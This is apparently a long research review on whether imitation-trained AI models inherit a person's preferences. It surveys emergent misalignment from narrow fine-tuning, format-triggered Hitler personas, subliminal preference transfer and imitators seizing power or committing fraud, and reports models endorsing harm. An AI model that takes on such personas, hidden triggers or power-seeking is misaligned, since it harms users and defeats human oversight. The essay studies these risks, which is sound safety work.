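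The simulations' choices were also closer than people's to those that would earn the most. Toubia and colleagues found a related difference in the Allais problem, which tests independence, a condition for having a utility function. People were split between a safer and a riskier lottery, and their choices across two versions of the problem violated independence. Every twin chose the safer lottery in both versions, which satisfies independence. A utility function therefore describes the twins' choices on this task better than the people's, but the twins' utility function is wrong for everyone who preferred the riskier lottery.

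Another question was about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that prevents a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. If Alice were among the 45%, a twin choosing for her would probably accept the vaccine against her wishes, as would the twins of most other people who refused it.

The twins reproduced several other biases, such as responding differently to a gamble depending on whether its outcomes are described as gains or losses. But this may partly reflect text about psychology in the language models' training data. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment on defaults, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency.

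Researchers can also estimate a twin's utilities directly. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes building twins from customers' product reviews, having the twins choose between products with different features, and calculating how much the twins value each feature. These estimates would describe a customer's own utilities only if the customer made the same choices as the twin.

### A model of human choice in general

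In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to build one model of human behaviour across many psychological experiments. They fine-tuned a Llama language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). That is an average of about 170 choices per person, so the training data cover many people and tasks but contain very little about each person.

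*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) accepts that Centaur is good at predicting a participant's next response from their earlier ones. But when Centaur generates a whole run of responses itself, its behaviour differs systematically from people's. A model can easily have the first ability without being able to reproduce a person's behaviour on its own. Suppose someone playing two slot machines stays with the same machine 90% of the time. A model that always repeats the last choice predicts 90% of the person's choices correctly, but if it plays by itself, it never switches. Alice's system would have to generate its own run of responses as soon as its replies replaced hers.

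A more favourable paper, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), says that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human data, and that such models can simulate a chosen profile, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. But even a perfect simulation of that profile would represent a type of person, and two people who fit it could want very different things. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than GPT, though they note that the underlying Llama model or the way they presented the questions may have caused this.

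Other critics question what successful prediction would prove. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs alone would not distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. That distinction matters a great deal if having preferences requires some process inside the network that represents outcomes and chooses between them, but it matters little if the question is whether Alice's clients will receive the emails she would have sent.

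### A month on the phone

The existing study closest to the case of Alice's office uses records of ordinary phone use. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) collected screenshots from 20 people's phones for a month, covering 1,800 hours of use. A model that can read images turned the screenshots into descriptions of more than 360,000 actions.

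LongNAP reasons about what a person is doing, retrieves relevant notes it made earlier about that person, and then predicts their next few actions. It is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards predictions that resemble what the person did next. On held-out data, its average score was 79% higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of records, and 39% higher than the best model that received examples without further training.

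LongNAP was still far from a copy of the person. Another language model scored how similar each prediction was to what happened, from 0 to 1, and only 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5. Among the predictions LongNAP was most confident about, 26% did. A score of 0.5 is not very demanding. One sequence scored 0.52 after correctly predicting that the person would watch cricket and then check charts from an experiment, although most of the individual clicks were wrong.

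These figures are low partly because a person has many more possible next actions on a phone than sensible moves in a chess position. The scoring also compares predictions with automatic descriptions, which are imperfect. In a separate check on computer use, these descriptions averaged 0.70 when scored against ones written by people. All the data come from one month, so the study can't show whether a predictor would stay accurate after someone changed jobs or lost interest in a project.

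### Individuals, types and ways of speaking

The chess models have predicted some of the choices that distinguish one player from others, including characteristic mistakes, but they cover only one activity. The evidence on survey answers is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that their most detailed digital twins gave answers closer to those of twins built from demographics alone (an average difference of 0.13 of the scale) than to the people's own answers (0.25), so these twins mostly represented demographic types.

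The revised study by Park and colleagues found the same pattern for simulations based on demographics. These simulations agreed with one that had no personal information 75% of the time, but with the person only 61% of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, agreement with the simulation that had no personal information fell to 64%, and agreement with the person rose to 73%. These results are more individual than those of the earlier study, but it is hard to say why, because the newer study used a later model, richer information and questions closer to that information.

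How people speak seems to explain little of the simulations' accuracy. When Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered it to 67.1%, so a small part of what people said was enough for most of the accuracy.

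The results are much weaker for what people want when something is at stake, as in the money games. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people actually do, which is the kind of data Alice's firm has.

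## Whether training on narrow behaviour gives a model general preferences

Alice's firm would probably fine-tune a general language model on her records rather than train a network from scratch. The general model can already write as millions of different people. By porby's argument, such a broad model starts with almost no unconditional preferences, but the fine-tuning data cover only one writer in one kind of situation. The fine-tuned model could show her wish for renewals only when it writes under her name, or in everything it writes. Since early 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which they fine-tune a model on narrow behaviour, though mostly behaviour much worse than Alice's.

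### Ninety facts about one man

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) came closest to testing the imitation of a particular person. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples.

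All 90 questions also asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a later question didn't ask for that format, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. When a question did, the model often answered as Hitler might, even on subjects that the 90 harmless facts about his life didn't cover. In the runs by Dubiński and colleagues, it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning that they endorsed such things as harming or controlling people.

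The same thing can happen without training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put such facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions eventually fell from about 92 to about 53. Since no weights changed, the facts must have worked as evidence about who was speaking. A few facts can be strong evidence. If there were a million possible speakers and each fact independently fitted one in ten of them, six facts would leave one speaker on average.

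The model already had Hitler's opinions from its general training, so the 90 facts only had to indicate which person to portray. There are no books about Alice, so her emails would identify only a certain kind of account manager, but models do generalise to kinds of speaker. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeats another of these experiments, in which Qwen3-14B was trained only to answer numbers with place names such as "Danzig". The model then began to express German nationalism unprompted, although the training data contained none.

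In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned models to portray 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 answers for each character. To look for changes inside the network, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B claimed the character's identity 98% of the time. But for falsehoods the character would have believed, the probe's score moved only 5% of the way from its "false" level to its "true" level. When asked whether it was sure of such a claim, the model reaffirmed it 14% of the time.

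More intensive training, which also used the character's descriptions of itself, moved these falsehoods 12% of the way, and the model defended them 62% of the time. So a model can speak as someone with little change in what it represents as true, but more intensive training makes the change larger. The tests concerned facts rather than preferences. The prompt also always named the character, so the tests don't show what would happen under another name. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

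### From insecure code to general malice

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Two control experiments help explain this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The assistant's code was identical, but it was no longer evidence that the assistant was malicious.

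Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers from any one field made the model misaligned on a separate set of 44 questions, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

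Wang and colleagues used mostly synthetic data. When they fine-tuned on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Alice's emails are human-written and most of them are honest, so they are less like the data that produces the strongest effects.

The effect is also less widespread than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues' headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned versions of 12 open models on insecure and secure code and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them,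 I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models trained to write insecure code became misaligned elsewhere in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run. In most cases, the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before the wider misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the learned skill on average. A model can therefore learn a narrow behaviour without becoming misaligned more generally.

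Even the worst-affected models answered many questions normally, so none of these experiments produced a strictly unconditional preference. But the models' default behaviour did change, since they gave harmful answers in 6% or 20% of unrelated conversations where nothing in the context called for them.

### Explanations that appeal to characters

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates this activity into about 2.1 million features. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad advice wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

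Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to draw on a character the model had already learned to write, as the persona selection model would predict.

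Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) offers a simpler way to find such directions. A persona vector for a trait is the average internal activity when a model shows the trait, minus the average when it doesn't:

v = average(h | trait present) − average(h | trait absent),

where h is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity. In two small open models, adding a multiple of v made the trait stronger. The researchers could also predict which traits a set of training data would produce by measuring how strongly the data activated each vector. In another test, they added the "evil" vector during fine-tuning on harmful data and removed it afterwards. The models acquired less of the trait this way, because the added activity already accounted for the data and the weights had less reason to change. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on such data moves the model along that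 direction.

The effect of bad advice also depends on how a model encounters it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of bad financial or sports advice in a model's prompt. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32% to 34% of its scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents. Bad advice evidently changes what the speaker says later only if it looks like something the speaker said earlier.

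*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that these explanations extend beyond the particular data sets they are based on. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training makes some checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in pre-training) more misaligned and others slightly safer. If insecure code always led models to imitate a villain, the effect should not keep changing direction between checkpoints. The paper conjectures that the representations behind the effect break and recover during pre-training.

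Milder traits may spread more readily than malice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on advice from one field and tested them in others, such as health and car maintenance. Flattery and confidently making things up carried over much more strongly than an "evil" character did. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), flattery appeared at roughly the same rate on the training subject as on a different one, across four pairs of subjects. Alice's eagerness to keep her clients happy is closer to flattery than to malice.

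### A love of wolves, transmitted through numbers

In the experiments so far, the training data gave some indication of the speaker's character. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a preference can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

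Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be anything. Let the matrix J record how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size η, its weights move by

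Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

The dot product of the two steps is Δ_T · Δ_S = η|JΔ_T|². This is a positive number times a square, so it is never negative, and the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. If the teacher's step was a gradient step that increased its preference for wolves, the student's step will, to a first approximation, increase the student's preference for wolves or leave it unchanged.

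For example, a teacher and a student might start as identical networks with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero. In each network, the fondness for wolves is w₁, and the tendency to write a certain number is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Training the teacher raises its w₁ to 0.1, which raises its number tendency to 0.06. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent brings the student's number tendency to 0.06 by moving its weights to 0.036 and 0.048, so its fondness for wolves rises to 0.036. If the student's number tendency were −0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ instead, matching 0.06 would lower its fondness to −0.036. The transfer depends on the two networks using their weights in the same way, which is why a shared starting point matters.

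The theorem therefore does not apply to a human demonstrator. Alice has no weights near the model's own, so there is no Δ_T for the student's step to line up with. Her invoices might still reveal something about her other preferences, but only through patterns that a model could learn from anyone's data. The theorem could apply if she had drafted much of her email with an AI assistant built on the same model that the firm fine-tunes, because part of her record would then be the output of a teacher with the same starting point.

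The effect is also fragile in practice. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a single small step and sets no minimum for the size of the transfer. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves when fine-tuned with one system prompt and tested with another, at one LoRA setting.

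| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

When Nief and colleagues applied the added weights only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested. The preference had come to depend on a name, although nobody had designed the training to do this.

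### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A different line of research skips the fine-tuning and asks what finished models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices with the formula

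P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest ones went in circles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, and in open-ended questions they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

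An exchange rate like this can come from a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N lives from a country as a ln N + b, where b differs between countries. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because utility rises so slowly with the number of lives. But if each utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time.

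Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a rating scale. The model chose the neutral midpoint for every pair when the scale had one, but a ranking of countries reappeared when they removed the midpoint. In a separate test with 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

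Neither result settles whether a model has unconditional preferences. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers. Suppose a model picks outcome x 90% of the time when x comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 60%, which counts as a preference for x under the formula, even though the model usually picks the alternative when x comes second. A good fit shows that the combined choices form a consistent ranking, but not that the ranking would stay the same if the model played a different character.

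*Utility Engineering* itself contains evidence that training on narrow behaviour doesn't give a model general preferences. To compare models' politics with American politicians', Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the politicians and fitted utilities to the simulated choices. The same network produced many different rankings, depending on which politician the prompt named. The consistent ranking a model gives by default may therefore belong only to the assistant character.

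Khan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against an unconditional preference, because the preference between countries disappears when a neutral answer is available. But choosing the neutral midpoint could also be a habit from the model's training as a polite assistant. An operator who required a choice between two options would still get the ranking, and might act on it.

The characters that a prompt selects may also be inaccurate, so a model's preferences can depend on the name in the prompt without matching the named person's. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as human answers differed between countries. With prompts optimised for the task, they still differed 1.9 times as much.

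### What keeps a preference conditional

porby expects training to remove a preference that leaks into the wrong context, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of data takes away most of the contexts in which a leak would show.

In a simple example, the log-odds of a bad answer are −4.6 + g + n, where g applies in every context and n applies only to programming requests. Both start at zero, so 1% of answers are bad everywhere. If all the training examples are insecure code, every example pushes g and n up by the same amount. For the model to write insecure code 99% of the time, g + n must reach 9.2, so each rises to 4.6. Half of the answers outside programming are then bad, although the training data contain no bad answers outside programming. If the data also include many ordinary conversations in which 1% of answers are bad, any rise in g increases the loss on those conversations, so training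 returns g to zero and raises n to 9.2.

This simple model may also explain why early stopping helps. When the AI writes insecure code 90% of the time, the predicted rate elsewhere is 23%, less than half the rate at 99%. Stopping early had a larger effect in practice than this model predicts.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22%. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous and the others were safe. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip,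 but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In these cases, breadth kept the preference conditional, as porby's argument predicts, but only when the new data was broad. The range of text in GPT-4o's original training had not been enough. That range still matters because it leaves the model able to return readily to other behaviour. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment with about 200 good examples. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on deliberately artificial models. If a network contains several conditional policies, further training may change which one it expresses without changing the policies themselves. Consistent with this, Dubiński and colleagues found that after 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.4% of questions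 in the Python format, about ten times the rate for questions without that format.

A preference can also depend on a context that no one would expect. In a variant of the Hitler experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This nearly eliminated the persona when no instruction was present, but the same instruction brought it back almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back in many cases. These preferences all depended on context, but they appeared in contexts that did not call for them.

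Alice's records are ambiguous in a similar way. All her emails carry her name and come from the office. Suppose the firm mixes them with ordinary conversations, so that her wish for renewals can't spread to everything. Her name and the office setting still always occur together, so in the small model each would take half of the change, and an office email signed by Ben would show part of her preference. For training to attach the whole preference to her name, the firm would need to include examples of other people writing from the same kind of office with different aims.

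## What follows for the safety of imitation-trained systems

If the firm's training data link Alice's preferences to her name, and the system writes what she would write, its safety depends on how Alice would behave in its position and on what the system does when it cannot match her.

### Whether a good imitator would seize power

Cohen and Hutter begin by arguing that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be failing to imitate humans in both respects, and an advanced imitator would not make such basic mistakes. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person, which they consider a safe target. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to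 make each step leading to it plausible.

In an online discussion of this argument, a critic objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so the lack of examples is little evidence of how many people would want to. A defender replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could dominate anyone with it. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would be behaving unlike a person. Their clearest disagreement was over how many people would want to acquire 10 trillion dollars without broad consent. The defender thought very few would, while the critic would be surprised if fewer than 10% did.

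The critic also expected imitators to be safe, but only because imitation seemed unlikely to make them enormously powerful. On that view, they could become unsafe as they grew more capable.

The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. There are no records of people who could easily have taken over the world and chose not to, but there is plenty of evidence that people don't want their families and friends to die. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore gives fairly strong reason to think an imitator wouldn't deliberately cause extinction. It gives less reason to rule out tyranny or fraud, since people have committed both.

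A system can also be more dangerous than Alice even if it matches her in every reply. Suppose she would do something disastrous, such as selling a client's secrets, in one of every 10 million emails. At 50 emails a day and 250 working days a year, she writes 500,000 emails in a 40-year career, so the chance that she ever does it is about 5%. A thousand copies of the system, each working ten times as fast as she does, would write 125 million emails a year, and on average 12 or 13 of those would be disastrous. Nobody could discover this added danger by comparing a sample of the system's emails with hers.

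The defender expected many imitators to exist at once and to restrain one another. Whether they would restrain one another depends on whom they imitate. Suppose one person in 20 would abuse a certain power, and nobody can tell who. If a firm gives this power to 1,000 faithful copies of Alice in the same situation, there is a 95% chance that none of them abuses it and a 5% chance that they all do. If it gives the power to imitations of 1,000 different people, about 50 will probably abuse it, but the other 950 or so can oppose them.

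### When the person would not be safe either

Some writers use the term "human safety problems" for the possibility that people are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Alice's honesty developed among colleagues who could check her work and customers who could complain. It might not survive years of unchecked power or a stream of arguments designed to mislead her. A perfect imitation would have the same weaknesses, and might face such conditions much more often than she does.

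Being an imitation is one unusual circumstance. A client might ask the system about Alice's childhood, which her office records don't cover. A good imitator would give a plausible answer, but it might later read evidence that the memory was invented. A person who discovered that their memories were false might panic, and a faithful imitator might write as that person would. In another online discussion, a critic asked whether imitators that managed other imitators might develop ambitions to reshape the world.

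A defender of imitation replied that well-adjusted people would not kill everyone, however strange their situation became. Small errors in copying their values should not change this, because complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. The defender proposed checking what the real people do when the system asks them to choose an action. If they don't try to take over the world or wonder whether they are real, a good imitator shouldn't either.

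This check is useful for ordinary work, but it cannot cover the most worrying case. We can ask the real Alice to imagine that she is software running in a thousand copies, but she would answer as someone who knows that she isn't. The reply also addresses only extinction. A panicking imitator could seriously harm a client without endangering humanity.

### What an imitator does when it cannot match the person

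Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, which would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. Christiano thinks several objections to copycats can be answered. For example, the user can demonstrate tasks by operating the system by remote control, so that the demonstrations have the same form as the system's own actions. Another AI can help the user with movements that are too hard to control by hand.

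He thinks a different problem is much more serious. Machines and people have different abilities, so a machine will probably be unable to match a person exactly in any complicated activity, even if it is better than people at other things.

His example is a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over after adding the second block the other 5% of the time. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. If it does, its KL divergence from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks them that way.

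The logarithmic loss favours failure too. Suppose the robot can give fast success only a tiny probability. It must divide the rest between slow success and failure. The records contain failures but no slow successes, so moving probability from slow success to failure always lowers the loss. But the person would rather the robot stack the blocks slowly than fail.

Alice's office could have the same problem. Suppose she answers 95% of complaints by phoning the client and then writing a letter based on the call. The other 5% get a standard line promising to look into the matter. If the system cannot predict which of 1,000 equally likely letters a call would have led to, it gives each a probability of about 0.1% and the standard line 5%. A system that always sends the most likely reply will send every client the standard line. One that draws a reply at random will send a detailed letter 95% of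 the time, almost always with the wrong details. Both use the same forecast, so the firm cannot choose between them by comparing their losses. A letter asking the client what happened would be better than either, but Alice never writes one because she phones instead.

A defender of imitation has replied that a good approximation of ideal prediction will learn everything it can about human behaviour. On this view, wanting the robot to stack the blocks anyway means wanting a more capable system that is also safe. That may be true, but it doesn't restore the simple guarantee, because in Arbital's version of the problem the result depends on how a system approximates an objective it cannot meet.

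Christiano's most obvious remedy is to have the system maximise something. It could infer the person's goals and pursue them, or choose actions that a human judge would rate as good reproductions of the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible and the only response that researchers really understand. But avoiding the dangers of maximisation was a main reason to choose imitation.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

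The system could instead leave the decision to Alice when it is unsure what she would do. Cohen and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm and prove some of its properties. Their examples include a case like Alice's, in which a sales representative emails potential clients. Most earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt, but a relationship with a client cannot be restarted.

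The algorithm has a list of possible policies, or models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. It then repeats these steps:

- Whenever the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The system's own actions do not change the weights.
- It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
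- For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability.
- These lowest probabilities often add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, the system might have three models of how Alice responds when a client wants an earlier deadline.

| | Weight | Agrees | Refuses | Asks for time | Chance of asking Alice |
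|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| System with α = 0.1 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| System with α = 0.01 | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The system ignores the third model and usually acts by itself when α is 0.1, but when α is 0.01 it takes that model into account and asks Alice 70% of the time.

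Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurant features, such as vegetarian dishes or a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. The system started with about half a million models of her, and a client would quit once the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the system asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps on average, so the system needed help with about 4% of requests.

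The theorems are more general than this test. Let θ_t be the chance of asking at step t, |A| the number of available actions, and w the correct model's starting weight. Then

expected sum of θ_t³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The right-hand side is finite, so the system must ask less often over time, though it may never stop. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be about 2.6. The system would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and its chance of asking at the millionth step would be 0.1%.

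With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model is always among those kept. If it is, the system's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

The most important result for safety concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that an event would happen within t steps if Alice made every choice. The probability that it happens with the system running, and that the correct model stays among the kept ones, is at most

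N / [log(N/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + (N/p)^(1/3)/3)]³, where N = t² × |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This bound approaches zero as p does. If Alice would almost never let something happen, the system is also unlikely to let it happen. This holds however bad the event would be, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a limit on how much harm an event could do.

In practice the bounds are extremely loose. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ_t³ is about 2 × 10^50, although the system asked only a few hundred times. Even in an easy case with ten steps, two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound on bad events falls below 100% only for events that would have a probability of roughly 10^−100 or less under Alice. The theorem shows which way the risk moves as p shrinks, but its bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate of the risk.

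A smaller α makes the system less likely to lose the correct model, but it may also make the system ask more questions. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the chance of losing the correct model is at most 1%. Cutting this limit to 0.1% requires an α ten times smaller, which makes the upper bound on the number of questions 1,000 times larger. The programmers also have to guess w, since they don't know which model is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest watching the demonstrator for a while first, which usually raises the correct model's weight.

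The proofs assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The results about events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. The faulty links that affected only the software's emails would violate this assumption. Alice also has to be available whenever the system queries her, and the method does not make her own choices safer.

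### Whether pure imitation can be powerful

If imitators are safe but weak, people who want more capable AI will build something else. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a fairly optimistic estimate of how capable predictive systems could be. They put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a period such as five years, and they hope this would be enough to help make the next, more powerful systems safe.

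They propose predicting what people would produce, which differs from putting an imitator in one person's place. They think a capable language model has to represent much of the world its text comes from, since what people write depends on their surroundings. An operator could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer, the model would have to work out what happened during that year, including what the researcher learned.

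An operator can directly specify only the text of a prompt, not the facts behind it. An email with Alice's name at the top could come from Alice, from a colleague using her account or from an AI that drafts her letters. If the text requires unusual ability, an AI author becomes more likely. Suppose 1% of authors are AIs, and one AI in 100 could write a certain brilliant business plan, compared with one human in a million. A predictor that reads the first half of the plan should think it about 100 times as likely that an AI wrote it as that a human did. It would then continue the plan as that AI would, whatever the AI's aims. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that make a human author likely, and accept that this limits the predictor to human ability.

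A model that predicts a helpful human assistant will say yes when asked whether it is human. The model could instead predict a person pretending to be an AI, but Hubinger and colleagues note that this makes the predicted person more likely to know they are being predicted.

A more pessimistic argument, from March 2026, is that a typical language model can't learn from experience the way people do. People's abilities grow because experience changes their brains, and over centuries people have invented whole sciences this way. The model's weights are fixed while it is in use. It can read notes about what happened earlier, but according to this argument, notes can't replace the changes in understanding that come from years of study.

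One example in the argument is a network trained to imitate another program as that program learns an Atari game over a million steps. The program improves by repeatedly changing its own weights, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with its own weights fixed. It might copy the moves it saw, but if the argument is right, it would not go on improving for another 10 million moves, as the original program might. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do so by considering every possible learning algorithm, but no real network can. The only practical way to find out what a large learning program will do after millions of updates is to run those updates, and a system that does this is no longer merely imitating.

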